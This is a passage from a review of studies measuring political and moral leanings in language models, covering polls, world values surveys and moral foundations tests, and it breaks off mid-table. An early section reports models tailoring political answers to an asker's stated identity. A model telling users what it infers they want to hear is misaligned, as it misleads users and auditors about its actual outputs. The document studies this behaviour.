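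Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only a little. Such an instruction raised text-davinci-003's score with Democrats from 0.718 to 0.767 and with Republicans from 0.679 to 0.748.

### Newer models and the person asking

Studies of later models still find a left lean. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, report that ChatGPT's values do not match those of the average American. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used the Wasserstein distance to compare six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Democrats and Republicans on 1,540 Pew questions. Each model was closer to Democrats on 57–63% of the questions.

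On many poll questions the parties barely differ, so which one a model is closer to is almost a matter of chance, and the remaining 37–43% doesn't prove a mixed profile. On the 293 questions with the widest party gaps, the models were closer to Democrats in 75–82% of cases. Being closer to Republicans on roughly a fifth of these questions is better evidence of a mix. But the study collected 30,990 responses in all, or about one per model, question and version of the prompt. Each model's "distribution" was therefore probably a single answer, and some of the exceptions may change if the models are asked again.

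Törnberg and Schimmel then changed only the asker's stated identity. On 500 divisive questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time by default. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. The researchers suggest that models treat a plain survey question as coming from an academic who expects a left-leaning answer. Two findings support this. The models predicted that an unidentified asker wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time, and introducing the asker as a university researcher changed the results by no more than five points.

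Both findings also fit a simpler explanation. A model that leans left for other reasons might attribute its own answer to an unknown asker, and its answers might not change after an introduction that reveals nothing about the asker's politics. The experiment can't rule this out, but it does show that a default poll score may not describe the answers given to a user whose political views are known.

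### Voters, legislators and judges

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, compared 31 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. They asked the models to vote on 495 bills that Congress considered in 2023 and 2024, decide 59 Supreme Court cases, and answer 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 voters. For the bills and court cases, they used a statistical method that places people who often vote the same way close together. For the survey, they reduced each person's answers to a single left-right score.

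Compared with legislators, the models were in the middle on the dimension that separates the two parties. On a second dimension, which political scientists usually link to civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. Most models fell between the court's liberal and conservative justices. Compared with voters, the models were closest to self-described strong Democrats. Even the two most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

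The models looked moderate when compared with politicians and liberal when compared with voters. The comparison group matters, but the questions also differed. A survey question about abortion makes the political sides obvious, while the description of a bill may not. A model that can't tell which party supports a bill will vote with each party some of the time and end up in the middle. The court results suggest a similar problem. The models often disagreed with both the liberal and the conservative justices in cases the court decided unanimously, and ideology is unlikely to explain that.

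Each prompt also told the model to pretend to be a US voter, a judge or a member of the House of Representatives, so the replies are not default answers. They may instead be guesses about what a typical voter would say. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer every time. This makes the results repeatable, but a model that favors an answer 51 to 49 gets the same result as one that favors it 99 to 1.

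### When a moderate average hides extreme views

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a model can look moderate because its extreme views on different topics cancel out. Suppose a researcher scores models' views on five issues from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). One model scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and another scores 1, 1, 0, −1, −1. Both average 0. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, shows the difference, since it is 0 for the first model and 0.8 for the second.

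To see how common such offsetting is, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each survey answer as +1 if it was conservative and −1 if it was liberal, then calculated the variance for every model and voter. The variance can't show this, because the square of either code is 1, which makes the variance equal to 1 minus the square of the mean. It therefore adds no information beyond the mean. A model that gives 23 liberal and 23 conservative answers has a variance of 1, whether it is liberal on some topics and conservative on others or gives mixed answers within each topic. The coding also can't identify a consistent moderate, because no answer counts as 0.

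The variances therefore show only how one-sided a set of answers is. The median voter's variance of about 0.8 means that roughly 72% of their answers fell on one side. Most models were more consistent than the median voter by this measure, but less consistent by a second measure, which uses the uncertainty around each estimated ideology.

The scores for separate topics are better evidence than the averages, which hide opposed positions in some models. Mistral Nemo, from the French company Mistral, is the clearest case. It was strongly liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and policing. GPT-4o was close to strong Democrats, or further left, on nearly every topic. Grok departed from the liberal pattern on climate, where it was the most conservative model, and a DeepSeek model did the same on government spending.

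It is less certain whether those positions are extreme. The 2022 survey had only four questions on immigration, so if each answer counts as +1 or −1, one different answer moves the average by 0.5. The comparison with partisans is also uneven because it sets a single model's score against a group's average. Suppose strong Democrats give the liberal answer 85% of the time, so their average is −0.7. A model that gives four liberal answers scores −1 and looks more extreme than they do. But if a person's answers to the four questions were unrelated, about half of strong Democrats would also score −1 (0.85⁴ = 0.52). A fair test would compare the model with individual voters.

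### Separate axes and political types

A less detailed alternative to topic scores is to separate economic from social views. The Economist did this in 2026 with questions from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of the American electorate, and adapted a method from the political scientist Lee Drutman to place models among US voters. According to the excerpts in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), most models leaned left when the questions were in English, and the magazine concluded that in American terms they are Democrats. Grok models were more centrist on economic issues but as liberal as the rest on social ones. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model and the only one that did not favour affirmative action for women and minorities.

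The blog's author writes that all the models in The Economist's chart were far closer to Joe Biden's 2020 voters than to Donald Trump's. This can be true of DeepSeek V3.2 only if its economic answers were well to the left.

The Economist separately asked the models whether schools should teach children that gender identity can differ from biological sex. ChatGPT generally agreed, Claude set out both sides without choosing, and Grok rejected the idea. They all took much the same position on same-sex marriage. Grok's liberal position on the social axis is therefore a poor predictor of its answers about gender identity, the issue that best separates progressives from other liberals in Pew's typology.

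Some organisations sort people into types instead of placing them on an axis. More in Common divides the British public into seven segments by social attitudes. In *The seven segments and AI*, it describes giving its quiz to five chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini were classed as Progressive Activists, the most left-wing and politically engaged segment. Claude, Grok and DeepSeek were classed as Incrementalist Left, a segment that holds progressive views on the economy and social issues but prefers gradual change. Together, the two segments make up only a third of the British public.

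More in Common says that it used the free versions of the chatbots, but does not report its prompts, model versions, test dates or number of runs. Readers therefore cannot tell whether ChatGPT was firmly among the Progressive Activists or one answer away from another segment. The organisation suggests that the models lean left because developers train them to be inoffensive, and agreeing that compassion is the most crucial virtue is an inoffensive answer. This is plausible, but the quiz did not test it. Researchers could test it by checking whether models also give the inoffensive answer when it is a conservative one.

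Brookings described its quiz tests in much more detail. Its researchers asked every question in a new chat and copied the wording of a 2024 study by David Rozado to look for changes since then. Grok, which moved to the right, was the only mainstream chatbot that had clearly shifted. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social media company, came out as "outsider left" on Pew's quiz, although the sources it cited were conservative. Brookings attributes this to the AI search engine that Truth Search runs on.

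The Brookings tests also cast doubt on one of More in Common's results. Gemini refused to answer the Brookings questions even after repeated reminders, saying that an AI has no political beliefs, yet More in Common assigned it to a segment. The chatbot may have changed between the tests, or More in Common may have worded its prompts differently, but readers can't tell which because More in Common's method is unpublished.

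### Refusals, option order and old polls

How often a model refuses depends partly on how researchers collect its answers. The models that Santurkar and colleagues tested chose the refusal option as rarely as 1–2% of the time, even though their developers had encouraged some of them to avoid taking sides. The method contributes to this low rate because comparing only the probabilities of the option letters discards everything else the model might have written, including a sentence declining to answer. In the worked example, half of the probability went to words outside the options, and some of it could have gone to refusals.

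Chatbots that write full replies can refuse openly, but the result depends on how hard researchers press them to answer. Brookings's reminders got most chatbots to answer, but on the Pew quiz question that asks for ratings of the two parties from 0 to 100, nearly all either refused or gave both parties 50. Gab's Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Researchers can't assign a type until every quiz question has an answer, so they have to treat an evasive 50 as a moderate opinion.

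Forcing a choice also makes the order of the options matter. If a model tends to pick option A regardless of its content, the order in the poll will make the model look liberal on some questions and conservative on others. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different option orders and prompt templates, and their main results held. Researchers can also average the answers over both orders, but this can raise the score of a model that has no opinion on the question. Suppose the 70/20/10/0 split in the worked example came entirely from a preference for the first option. Reversing the options would produce 0/10/20/70, and the average would be 35/15/15/35. Against the same people, the score would rise from 0.63 to 0.90. Reporting how much the answers change between orders is therefore better than publishing only the average.

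The order of the questions seems to matter less. Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, describes a test in which 16 leading models took the same political quiz dozens of times. Rearranging and rewording the questions made almost no difference to the results.

Another weakness is that the human answers are often years older than the models. The Economist compared models available in 2026 with voters from 2020. A model that always gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question gets a score equal to the share of people who agree with it, so the fall since 2021 in acceptance of changing one's gender would by itself lower an accepting model's score by about 0.08. Aldahoul and colleagues reduced this problem by repeating their comparison with the 2024 edition of the voter survey, but that edition had 36 suitable questions instead of 46 and covered taxes instead of policing.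 Pew has also redrawn the groups in the quiz that Brookings used, so Grok's label of "establishment liberal" doesn't correspond to any group in the 2026 typology.

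## World surveys of values put to models

The World Values Survey, which has covered nearly 100 countries since 1981, makes it possible to check whether a model that looks progressive to Americans would look ordinary to Swedes, which a poll of one country cannot show. According to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), the survey runs in waves, and a random sample of adults in each country answers largely the same questions in that country's official languages. The seventh and latest wave covered 66 countries between 2018 and 2023, so its answers are now at least three years old.

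### How ten questions become a map

The survey's best-known product is a map that places countries on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the horizontal from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal freedom. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built the map from only ten questions.

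Five of the questions mainly measure how secular a person is: how important God is in their life, how justifiable abortion is, how proud they are of their nationality, whether greater respect for authority would be good, and which qualities children should learn at home. Obedience and religious faith count as traditional, and independence as secular. The other five mainly measure self-expression: how happy the person is, how justifiable homosexuality is, whether they trust most people, whether they have signed a petition, and whether their country should put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and a greater say in government. In the wording that *EthosGPT* (2025) reproduces, respondents rate abortion and homosexuality from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), but happiness from 1 to 4.

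To make such answers comparable, researchers convert each one to a standard score,

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

where *x* is the answer, *m* is the average answer and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. Factor analysis, a technique that finds which answers tend to go together, then gives each question a weight. A person's position on an axis is the weighted sum of their standard scores, and a country's position is the average for its people.

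The self-expression axis combines one moral opinion with mood, trust and political activity, so someone can hold progressive moral views and score low, or score high without them. Suppose the five questions on this axis had equal weights of 0.2, and someone who considers homosexuality always justifiable scored +2 on that question. If this person is also unhappy (−1) and distrustful (−0.5), has never signed a petition (−0.5), and puts order and stable prices first (−1), their position is 0.2 × (2 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1) = −0.2, on the survival side. None of the ten questions behind the two axes covers the death penalty, assisted dying, gender identity or wealth.

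Some of the questions also make little sense for a model, such as whether it has ever signed a petition. It is unclear what a model's answer about its happiness would measure.

### From five GPT models to 25 models

In 2024, Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten of the survey's questions and compared their answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) reports that all five models' answers resembled those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's in 71–81% of cases, but large gaps remained, especially for poorer countries.

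The Economist ran a larger test in 2026, with 25 models from several companies. Most of them were in the same corner of the map as the Western liberal democracies. According to Why Evolution Is True, the chart shows that the models were generally more secular and more self-expressive than those countries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were the furthest towards self-expression and were next to each other on the map (Tunguz, 2026).

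The company behind a model was a poor predictor of its position. Tunguz notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had nearly the same position, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash were far apart. He concludes that training choices matter more than the laboratory. The map can't establish that, because it shows the models' positions but not the causes. Still, the gap between the two DeepSeek models is a good reason not to generalize about "DeepSeek's values" from one model.

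The secular axis is a bad measure of progressive opinion. Grok's answers were more sympathetic to religion than the other models' but just as liberal on American social issues. The map also doesn't show that the models disagree about wealth. When asked whether very rich people usually deserve their success, Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed outright.

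### Neutral on most topics, progressive on a few

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) provides the most direct evidence of a mixed profile. The study used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Hofstede Values Survey Module, a questionnaire about work and society that grew out of surveys of a multinational company's employees. It put them to ten models in 11 languages, each paired with one country, and ran every version of a prompt 12 times, producing 332,640 responses. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which newer versions have since replaced.

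Questions were ambiguous when the prompt didn't specify a perspective. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how important leisure time was in its life, it sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI needs no leisure. Other models also switched between answering as a person and as a machine. The researchers therefore limited their analysis of values to prompts that told the model to reply from the perspective of a human, or of a person of a named nationality, so their results don't describe the models' default answers.

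With these prompts, the models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but took progressive stances on some, such as social tolerance. This was true of models from American, European and Chinese companies. Overall, their answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. People in these four countries answer the survey similarly, so a model that resembles one group will tend to resemble the others.

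Answers to the questions about whether something is justifiable show how selective the pattern is. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) across the countries in the study. A higher figure means answers differ more between countries.

| Is it justifiable? | People | Models answering as "a human" in each country's language | Models answering in English as a person of each nationality |
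|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Sex before marriage | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Abortion | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Euthanasia | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Suicide | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

People in different countries disagree strongly about all five. The models gave nearly the same answer about homosexuality in every language, nearly always an accepting one, but their answers about suicide varied about as much as people's did. The measure somewhat exaggerates this contrast because it divides the standard deviation by the average, which makes variation look smaller when answers are high. A standard deviation of 1 gives 0.5 when the average is 2, but 0.11 when the average is 9.

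How far this counts as a mixed profile depends on what "neutral" means. An answer in the middle of a scale may not be the mainstream view. If half of a population rates abortion at 1 and the other half rates it at 10, the average is 5.5, but nobody holds a view near it. The evidence for progressive stances on tolerance is therefore stronger than the evidence for mainstream views on other topics. Only a comparison of full answer distributions, country by country, could settle whether those other views are mainstream.

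### Answers beyond every national average

Pourdavood, an independent researcher, chose 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ widely and asked Claude Sonnet 4 each one five times. The prompt asked for the option that best represented the model's view. Claude refused in 15% of the runs. It gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions that had more than one usable answer. On 31 of the 47, its answers lay entirely outside the range of 90 countries' averages, which Pourdavood calls "beyond-human extremity". The table gives examples.

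| Question | Scale | Claude Sonnet 4 | Range of national averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 1–10 | 10 | 1.12–9.02 |
| The death penalty is justifiable | 1–10 | 1 | 1.67–7.18 |
| Parents beating children is justifiable | 1–10 | 1 | 1.23–6.01 |
| Incomes should be more equal (1) or less equal (10) | 1–10 | 2 | 4.37–9.37 |
| Objects to drug addicts as neighbours (1) or does not (2) | 1–2 | 2 | 1.01–1.64 |

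The name is misleading, because many people give these answers. The question about drug addicts is the clearest example. It has two possible answers, 1 and 2, and the highest national average is 1.64, so 64% of people in that country gave the same answer as Claude, 2. An answer of 1 would also have fallen outside the range of national averages, because the least tolerant country averages 1.01. On any two-option question, every respondent's answer falls outside that range unless some country is unanimous. All eight of the study's questions about tolerance concern unwelcome neighbours, so they could add to the count whichever way the model answered.

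Something similar happens at the ends of longer scales. A country can average 10 on the question about homosexuality only if everybody there answers 10. The most accepting country averages 9.02. If the people there who chose a lower number averaged 6, about three-quarters of the population chose 10, the same answer as Claude.

National averages always vary less than people do, because averaging removes the differences inside each country. If every country counts equally,

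variance among people = average variance within countries + variance among national averages

Suppose the answers to a survey question have a standard deviation of 2.5 within each country, and the national averages have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard deviation among all people is then √(2.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.9. A model four points from the world average would be 2.7 standard deviations from it when compared with national averages, which would look extraordinary, but only 1.4 when compared with individual people. If people's answers followed a bell curve, about one person in 12 would be at least that far from the average in the same direction.

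Some of Claude's answers are nevertheless far from every national average. Its 2 on income equality is more than two points below the lowest average. It also answered 1 on whether the army taking over from an incompetent government is an essential part of democracy, where the lowest average is 2.87. The combination of answers could be even rarer, since few people may give the most tolerant or egalitarian answer on dozens of questions. The study doesn't show how few, because it compared Claude with national averages, not with individual respondents.

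Claude's answers were also less uniform than Pourdavood's summary suggests. He writes that Claude took the most permissive position available on every moral question that did not involve harm. But in his own figures, Claude gave a 10 to homosexuality and sex before marriage, about 8 to divorce, 5 to prostitution and casual sex, and 3 to suicide. These answers are very liberal about relationships and in the middle on commercial and casual sex. Claude hardly looks extreme on the two-axis map, where its self-expression score of 1.881 is barely above Denmark's 1.869 and its secular score is close to Germany's.

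Pourdavood suggests that the cause may be Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. A principle such as choosing the least discriminatory response has no natural stopping point, so a model that applies it consistently will end up at the edge of the scale. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the study tested only Claude models. The Economist's map is some evidence against it, since the two models furthest towards self-expression came from Google and Alibaba.

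Grouping individual respondents gives a different picture of whom models resemble. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted participants in the World Values Survey into five types by their scores on Schwartz's basic values, a psychological scheme that includes self-direction and power (status and control over others). Current models came closest to the smallest type, which makes up 10.5% of respondents and combines extreme scores on power with a strong attachment to self-direction. This type is most common in South America and Eastern Europe, whereas Claude resembled Northern European countries in Pourdavood's test. The two results may not conflict, because people answering Schwartz's questions rate how much they resemble someone with a given goal, rather than judging whether abortion or homosexuality is wrong. The closest of the five types could also be a poor match for the models.

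### From Sweden to Bulgaria

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared models with individuals as well as countries. They used the European Social Survey, which questioned 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. Their ten models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, so the test is more current than most. They asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, without assigning it a role, and kept its most frequent answer to each question. They then scored how close each model's answers were to each person's.

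On average, Swedes were closest to the ten models and Bulgarians were furthest away. The gap between them was 0.0896 on a scale that runs up to 1, or about one point on an 11-point question and less than half a point on a five-point one. The difference is consistent but not large. Sweden's lead doesn't seem to come from having more graduates or fewer religious people, since the gaps between countries hardly changed when the researchers reweighted each sample to have the same social make-up.

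In the population as a whole, the models were closer to people who were better educated, richer and less religious. Protestants and Muslims were 0.051 apart, the widest gap between any two social groups. But when people were grouped by the five types of place they lived in, those on farms or in the countryside were closest to the models, which doesn't fit the stereotype of a progressive city-dweller.

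Differences between individuals were much larger than those between nations. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how closely people agreed with a model, depending on the model. Adding 15 social characteristics, including age, income and religion, raised the figure to between 28% and 43%. Most of the variation among Europeans therefore remains unexplained, which is another reason not to treat a country's average as the view of its people.

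The scores are less informative about moral views in particular. Of the 47 questions, 21 ask about Schwartz's values, and others concern trust, climate change and the European Union. The researchers also removed eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. On the Schwartz questions alone, country explained much less of the variation for most models. Sweden's closeness may therefore come more from concrete political opinions than from basic values.

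A high score could also come from avoiding strong answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was closest to Europeans overall, at 0.745, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from any other answer. Claude Sonnet 4, in Pourdavood's test, favoured the ends of the scale. The two tests used different questions, but the contrast suggests that extreme answers are not a fixed trait of Claude models.

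### The same moral questions in many languages

All the models in the European test answered in English, which may have affected the results. Han and Liu asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models 260 World Values Survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and found that the answers grouped by language more than by model.

A model's answers can change with the language of the question without moving closer to the views of the people who speak it. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), of IMT Lucca in Italy and the University of Florence, compared GPT-4o mini's answers with those of people across the countries of the World Values Survey and its sister project, the European Values Study. They asked the model each of 13 questions about whether an action is justifiable ten times in every language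 that interviewers had used. For countries with several languages, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the interviews.

The answers differed between languages but matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Overall, the model made Western countries and the rest of the world look more alike than they are. The pattern depended on the subject, and four groups of questions behaved differently:

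- On benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating and bribery, the model condemned the behaviour almost everywhere, more strictly than people did.
- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around Western levels in every language.
- On the death penalty, suicide and prostitution, it was more accepting than people outside the West, with no consistent direction inside it.
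- On political violence, it was generally more permissive than people, and its answers varied more from country to country than theirs.

This is an unusual mix of views. The model's disapproval of cheating is mainstream nearly everywhere, though stricter than usual. Its views on sex and the end of life are mainstream in much of Western Europe, but elsewhere only a more liberal minority is likely to share them. Its tolerance of political violence fits neither description, since the public in every region largely rejects such violence. Vicario and colleagues suspect that the model's answer depends on how it interprets "political violence", which could vary with the translation.

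If the model's answers cluster around Western levels, it must have been more permissive than most people in non-Western countries on homosexuality, abortion and related questions, because Western publics are more accepting. Vicario and colleagues mistakenly write that it was more restrictive, though they later point out this difference between publics. The study covers only one small model, two generations behind OpenAI's current ones, and newer models may behave differently.

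### A model's own view and its estimate of other people's

"Is homosexuality justifiable?" asks for the respondent's own view, while "What would an average person say about homosexuality?" asks for an estimate of other people's. A liberal Swede could, without contradiction, answer 10 to the first, 5 to the second and 2 when asked about people in Egypt. Only the estimates have a right answer that a survey can check. A model that gives a more progressive answer than the public does is therefore mistaken if it was asked to estimate the public's view, but only disagrees with the public if it was asked for its own.

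Some studies of world values ask models to estimate what people think, while others ask for the model's own view or leave this unclear. Tao and colleagues told the models to respond as "an average human being", which invites an estimate. *LLMs and Cultural Values* asked for the perspective of a human, which could mean the average person or any person. Pourdavood asked for the model's own view, and Wightman and colleagues asked the question without saying whose view they wanted. The same model could therefore look neutral in one study and progressive in another just because the prompts asked for different things.

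When models do estimate, they seem to underrate how much countries differ. When the models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* were asked in English to answer as a person of each nationality, their answers on homosexuality varied only about half as much as those of real people. A model's own accepting view may pull its estimates towards it, as people's opinions often do when they guess what others think. The models may also have learned about other countries mainly from English text written by outsiders. Models can also produce caricatures. When asked about an ideal job, Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade".

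A cleaner test would ask the same model for its own view, for its answer in the role of an Egyptian, and for the share of Egyptians who would choose each option. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) partly does this by comparing several kinds of country-specific prompt. It covers 101 World Values Survey questions, 13 countries and four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It has one response for each combination of model, prompt, country and question, 21,008 in total, so any answers that vary between runs will add noise to the comparison.

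Pourdavood's second experiment shows that a model can know which country a user is writing from without adopting that country's values. He rewrote the 55 questions as requests for advice, such as one from a parent whose son has just come out as gay, and began some of them by saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. In three-quarters of the comparisons with survey data, naming the country didn't change the position the advice implied. When the position did change, it moved towards local opinion 60% of the time. The experiment didn't test whether Claude knew what people in Egypt or Nigeria tend to think, because the users asked only what they should do.

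## Moral psychology questionnaires and short scenarios

World surveys record opinions one issue at a time, while some moral psychologists look for a few general concerns behind those opinions. Their best-known scheme is moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. It holds that people judge right and wrong through five kinds of quick intuition. Care is concern for the suffering of others, fairness covers justice and reciprocity, loyalty means standing by one's group, and authority means respect for leaders and traditions. Purity, which some researchers call sanctity, covers disgust, the sacred and the idea that people can degrade their own bodies. Later versions add liberty, which covers people's resentment of being dominated.

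### Liberals, conservatives and a mixed score

In 2009, Haidt, Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek reported that US liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, whereas conservatives weigh all five foundations more equally. Their sample was not representative. Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, note that the 2,212 participants were volunteers, of whom 1,174 called themselves liberal and 500 conservative.

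A high care score alone doesn't make a model progressive, since conservatives value care too. The liberal pattern combines high care and fairness with low loyalty, authority and purity. A model with a care score as high as liberals' and a purity score near the population average would have a mixed profile. Its opinions on particular issues could still be uniform, because the same foundation can support opposing positions. Concern for suffering, for example, can lead one person to support legal abortion and another to oppose it.

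Psychologists disagree about whether the foundations are really separate. A rival account, the theory of dyadic morality, reduces all moral judgement to perceived harm. On that view, people who condemn a disgusting act perceive a victim, so a purity score is another measure of care. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* summarises the evidence as favouring several foundations that overlap. Researchers also disagree about how many there are. A recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The split matters for politics because someone who wants equal incomes and someone who wants pay to match effort can both score high on a single fairness scale. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, note that some studies cast doubt on whether the standard questionnaire measures the same things in different populations.

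### Two ways of asking

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures abstract principles. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to judging right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) reproduces these items, which include whether someone was cruel, betrayed their group or violated standards of purity and decency. In the second part, respondents rate their agreement with general statements. Each part has 15 scored items and one check item. The check item in the first part is whether someone was good at maths, and a high rating suggests that the respondent isn't paying attention.

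Each of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, describes a specific violation of one moral foundation in a single sentence, and respondents rate how wrong it is. The ratings depend on the example as well as the foundation. Someone who rates cheating in a marathon as worse than breaking a curfew may care more about fairness than authority, or may think this example of cheating was more serious. A model's ratings therefore mean little until researchers compare them with people's ratings of the same vignettes.

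### 116 scenarios and 21 models

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, made that comparison for 21 models from six companies, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. He asked them to rate 116 of the scenarios from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and sent each scenario as a separate request so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. For most models he averaged ten answers. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, he averaged the three most likely answers, weighted by their probabilities. He then calculated each model's rating minus the average human rating in Clifford's study, whose respondents he describes as a nationally representative sample of US adults.

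| Foundation | Example of a scenario | Models' average rating compared with US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Care | A boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway | more severe |
| Fairness | A student copies a classmate's exam answers | more severe |
| Liberty | A man tells his fiancée to switch to his political party | more severe |
| Loyalty | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year | less severe (widest gap) |
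| Authority | A girl takes the car after curfew, against her father's orders | less severe |
| Purity | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it | less severe |
| None (social norm) | Someone refuses to replace an old rotary phone | less severe, except for Grok and Meta's models |

The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as Americans did, so the differences are matters of degree. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings. OpenAI's were the most lenient about disloyalty, and all of them except GPT-3.5 Turbo formed a separate cluster. The models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the US sample than the newer and more capable ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the sample, putting more weight on care, fairness and liberty and less on loyalty and authority.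 Models can differ in size, age and training at the same time, so this comparison can't show what caused the difference.

Kirgis concludes that most models lean towards liberal foundations. But he compared them only with the average American, so his results don't show whether the models resemble liberals or lean further in the same direction. Part of the pattern could also arise because models give more extreme ratings than people do. Suppose people rate a care violation 3 and a loyalty violation 1.5, and a model moves every rating 50% further from the midpoint of 2. The model's ratings are 3.5 and 1.25, which makes it look more concerned with care and less concerned with loyalty than people are, although it has only exaggerated the gap between their two ratings. Comparing care and loyalty scenarios that people rated as equally wrong would remove this effect.

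Kirgis raises another possible explanation for the loyalty gap. Loyalty scenarios often set loyalty against honesty, and companies train their models to be honest. The employee in the example is only telling competitors the truth about his company.

### Whether models' concern for purity is ordinary

Other tests seem to show the mixed profile described above. Oliver and colleagues had six models rate 90 of the vignettes, five times each, on the same 0–4 scale. On average across the models, fairness violations scored highest (2.86) and loyalty violations lowest (1.50). In some models, purity violations scored about as high as violations of the liberal foundations. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave purity violations an average of 2.36 and care violations 2.31, and Mistral's model gave purity violations 2.74 and fairness violations 2.75.

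These figures can't establish a mixed profile, because the study had no human comparison. The purity scenarios may just be more shocking than the others. Three of the six models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3) were also in Kirgis's sample, where the models on average rated purity violations less severely than Americans did. So a model's raw purity score can be high and still be lower than the public's.

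The models' ratings were mostly stable over the five rounds, but less so on loyalty. Gemini's loyalty ratings of individual scenarios hardly agreed from one round to the next. The prompt also included an instruction that answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have made the models look more consistent than they normally are.

More recently, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, paired vignettes of moral wrongs from seven categories (the six foundations, with care split into physical and emotional) and asked models which was worse. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick at six levels of severity, with each pair in both orders. When they averaged the results, four of the five models ranked the categories almost identically, with physical harm first, purity second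 or third, and loyalty last.

The rankings behind the averages were unstable. Reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking, or whether the choices fitted any ranking, in 26 of 30 combinations of a model and a severity level. In one case, it moved physical harm from first place to sixth in Grok's ranking, so an average would put it in the middle, where neither order had placed it. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, with the same result in both orders at three of the six levels. People had also rated the physical-harm vignettes as more severe than the loyalty ones at every level, so the top and bottom of the averaged ranking may partly reflect the examples used. The high position of purity justifies further testing but isn't firm evidence that the models mix progressive and mainstream views.

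### Default answers and political roles

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues compared models directly with liberals and conservatives. They tested four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and Wizard-Vicuna, an open model with few safeguards. Each model rated its agreement with general statements like those in the questionnaire, such as that loyalty to one's group matters more than individual concerns. The researchers then compared the models' pooled answers with those of the 2009 volunteers. By default, the models agreed more strongly than either political group on every foundation. The table shows the differences in points on a six-point scale.

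| Foundation | Models above liberals by | Models above conservatives by | Closer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 | liberals |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 | liberals |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 | conservatives |
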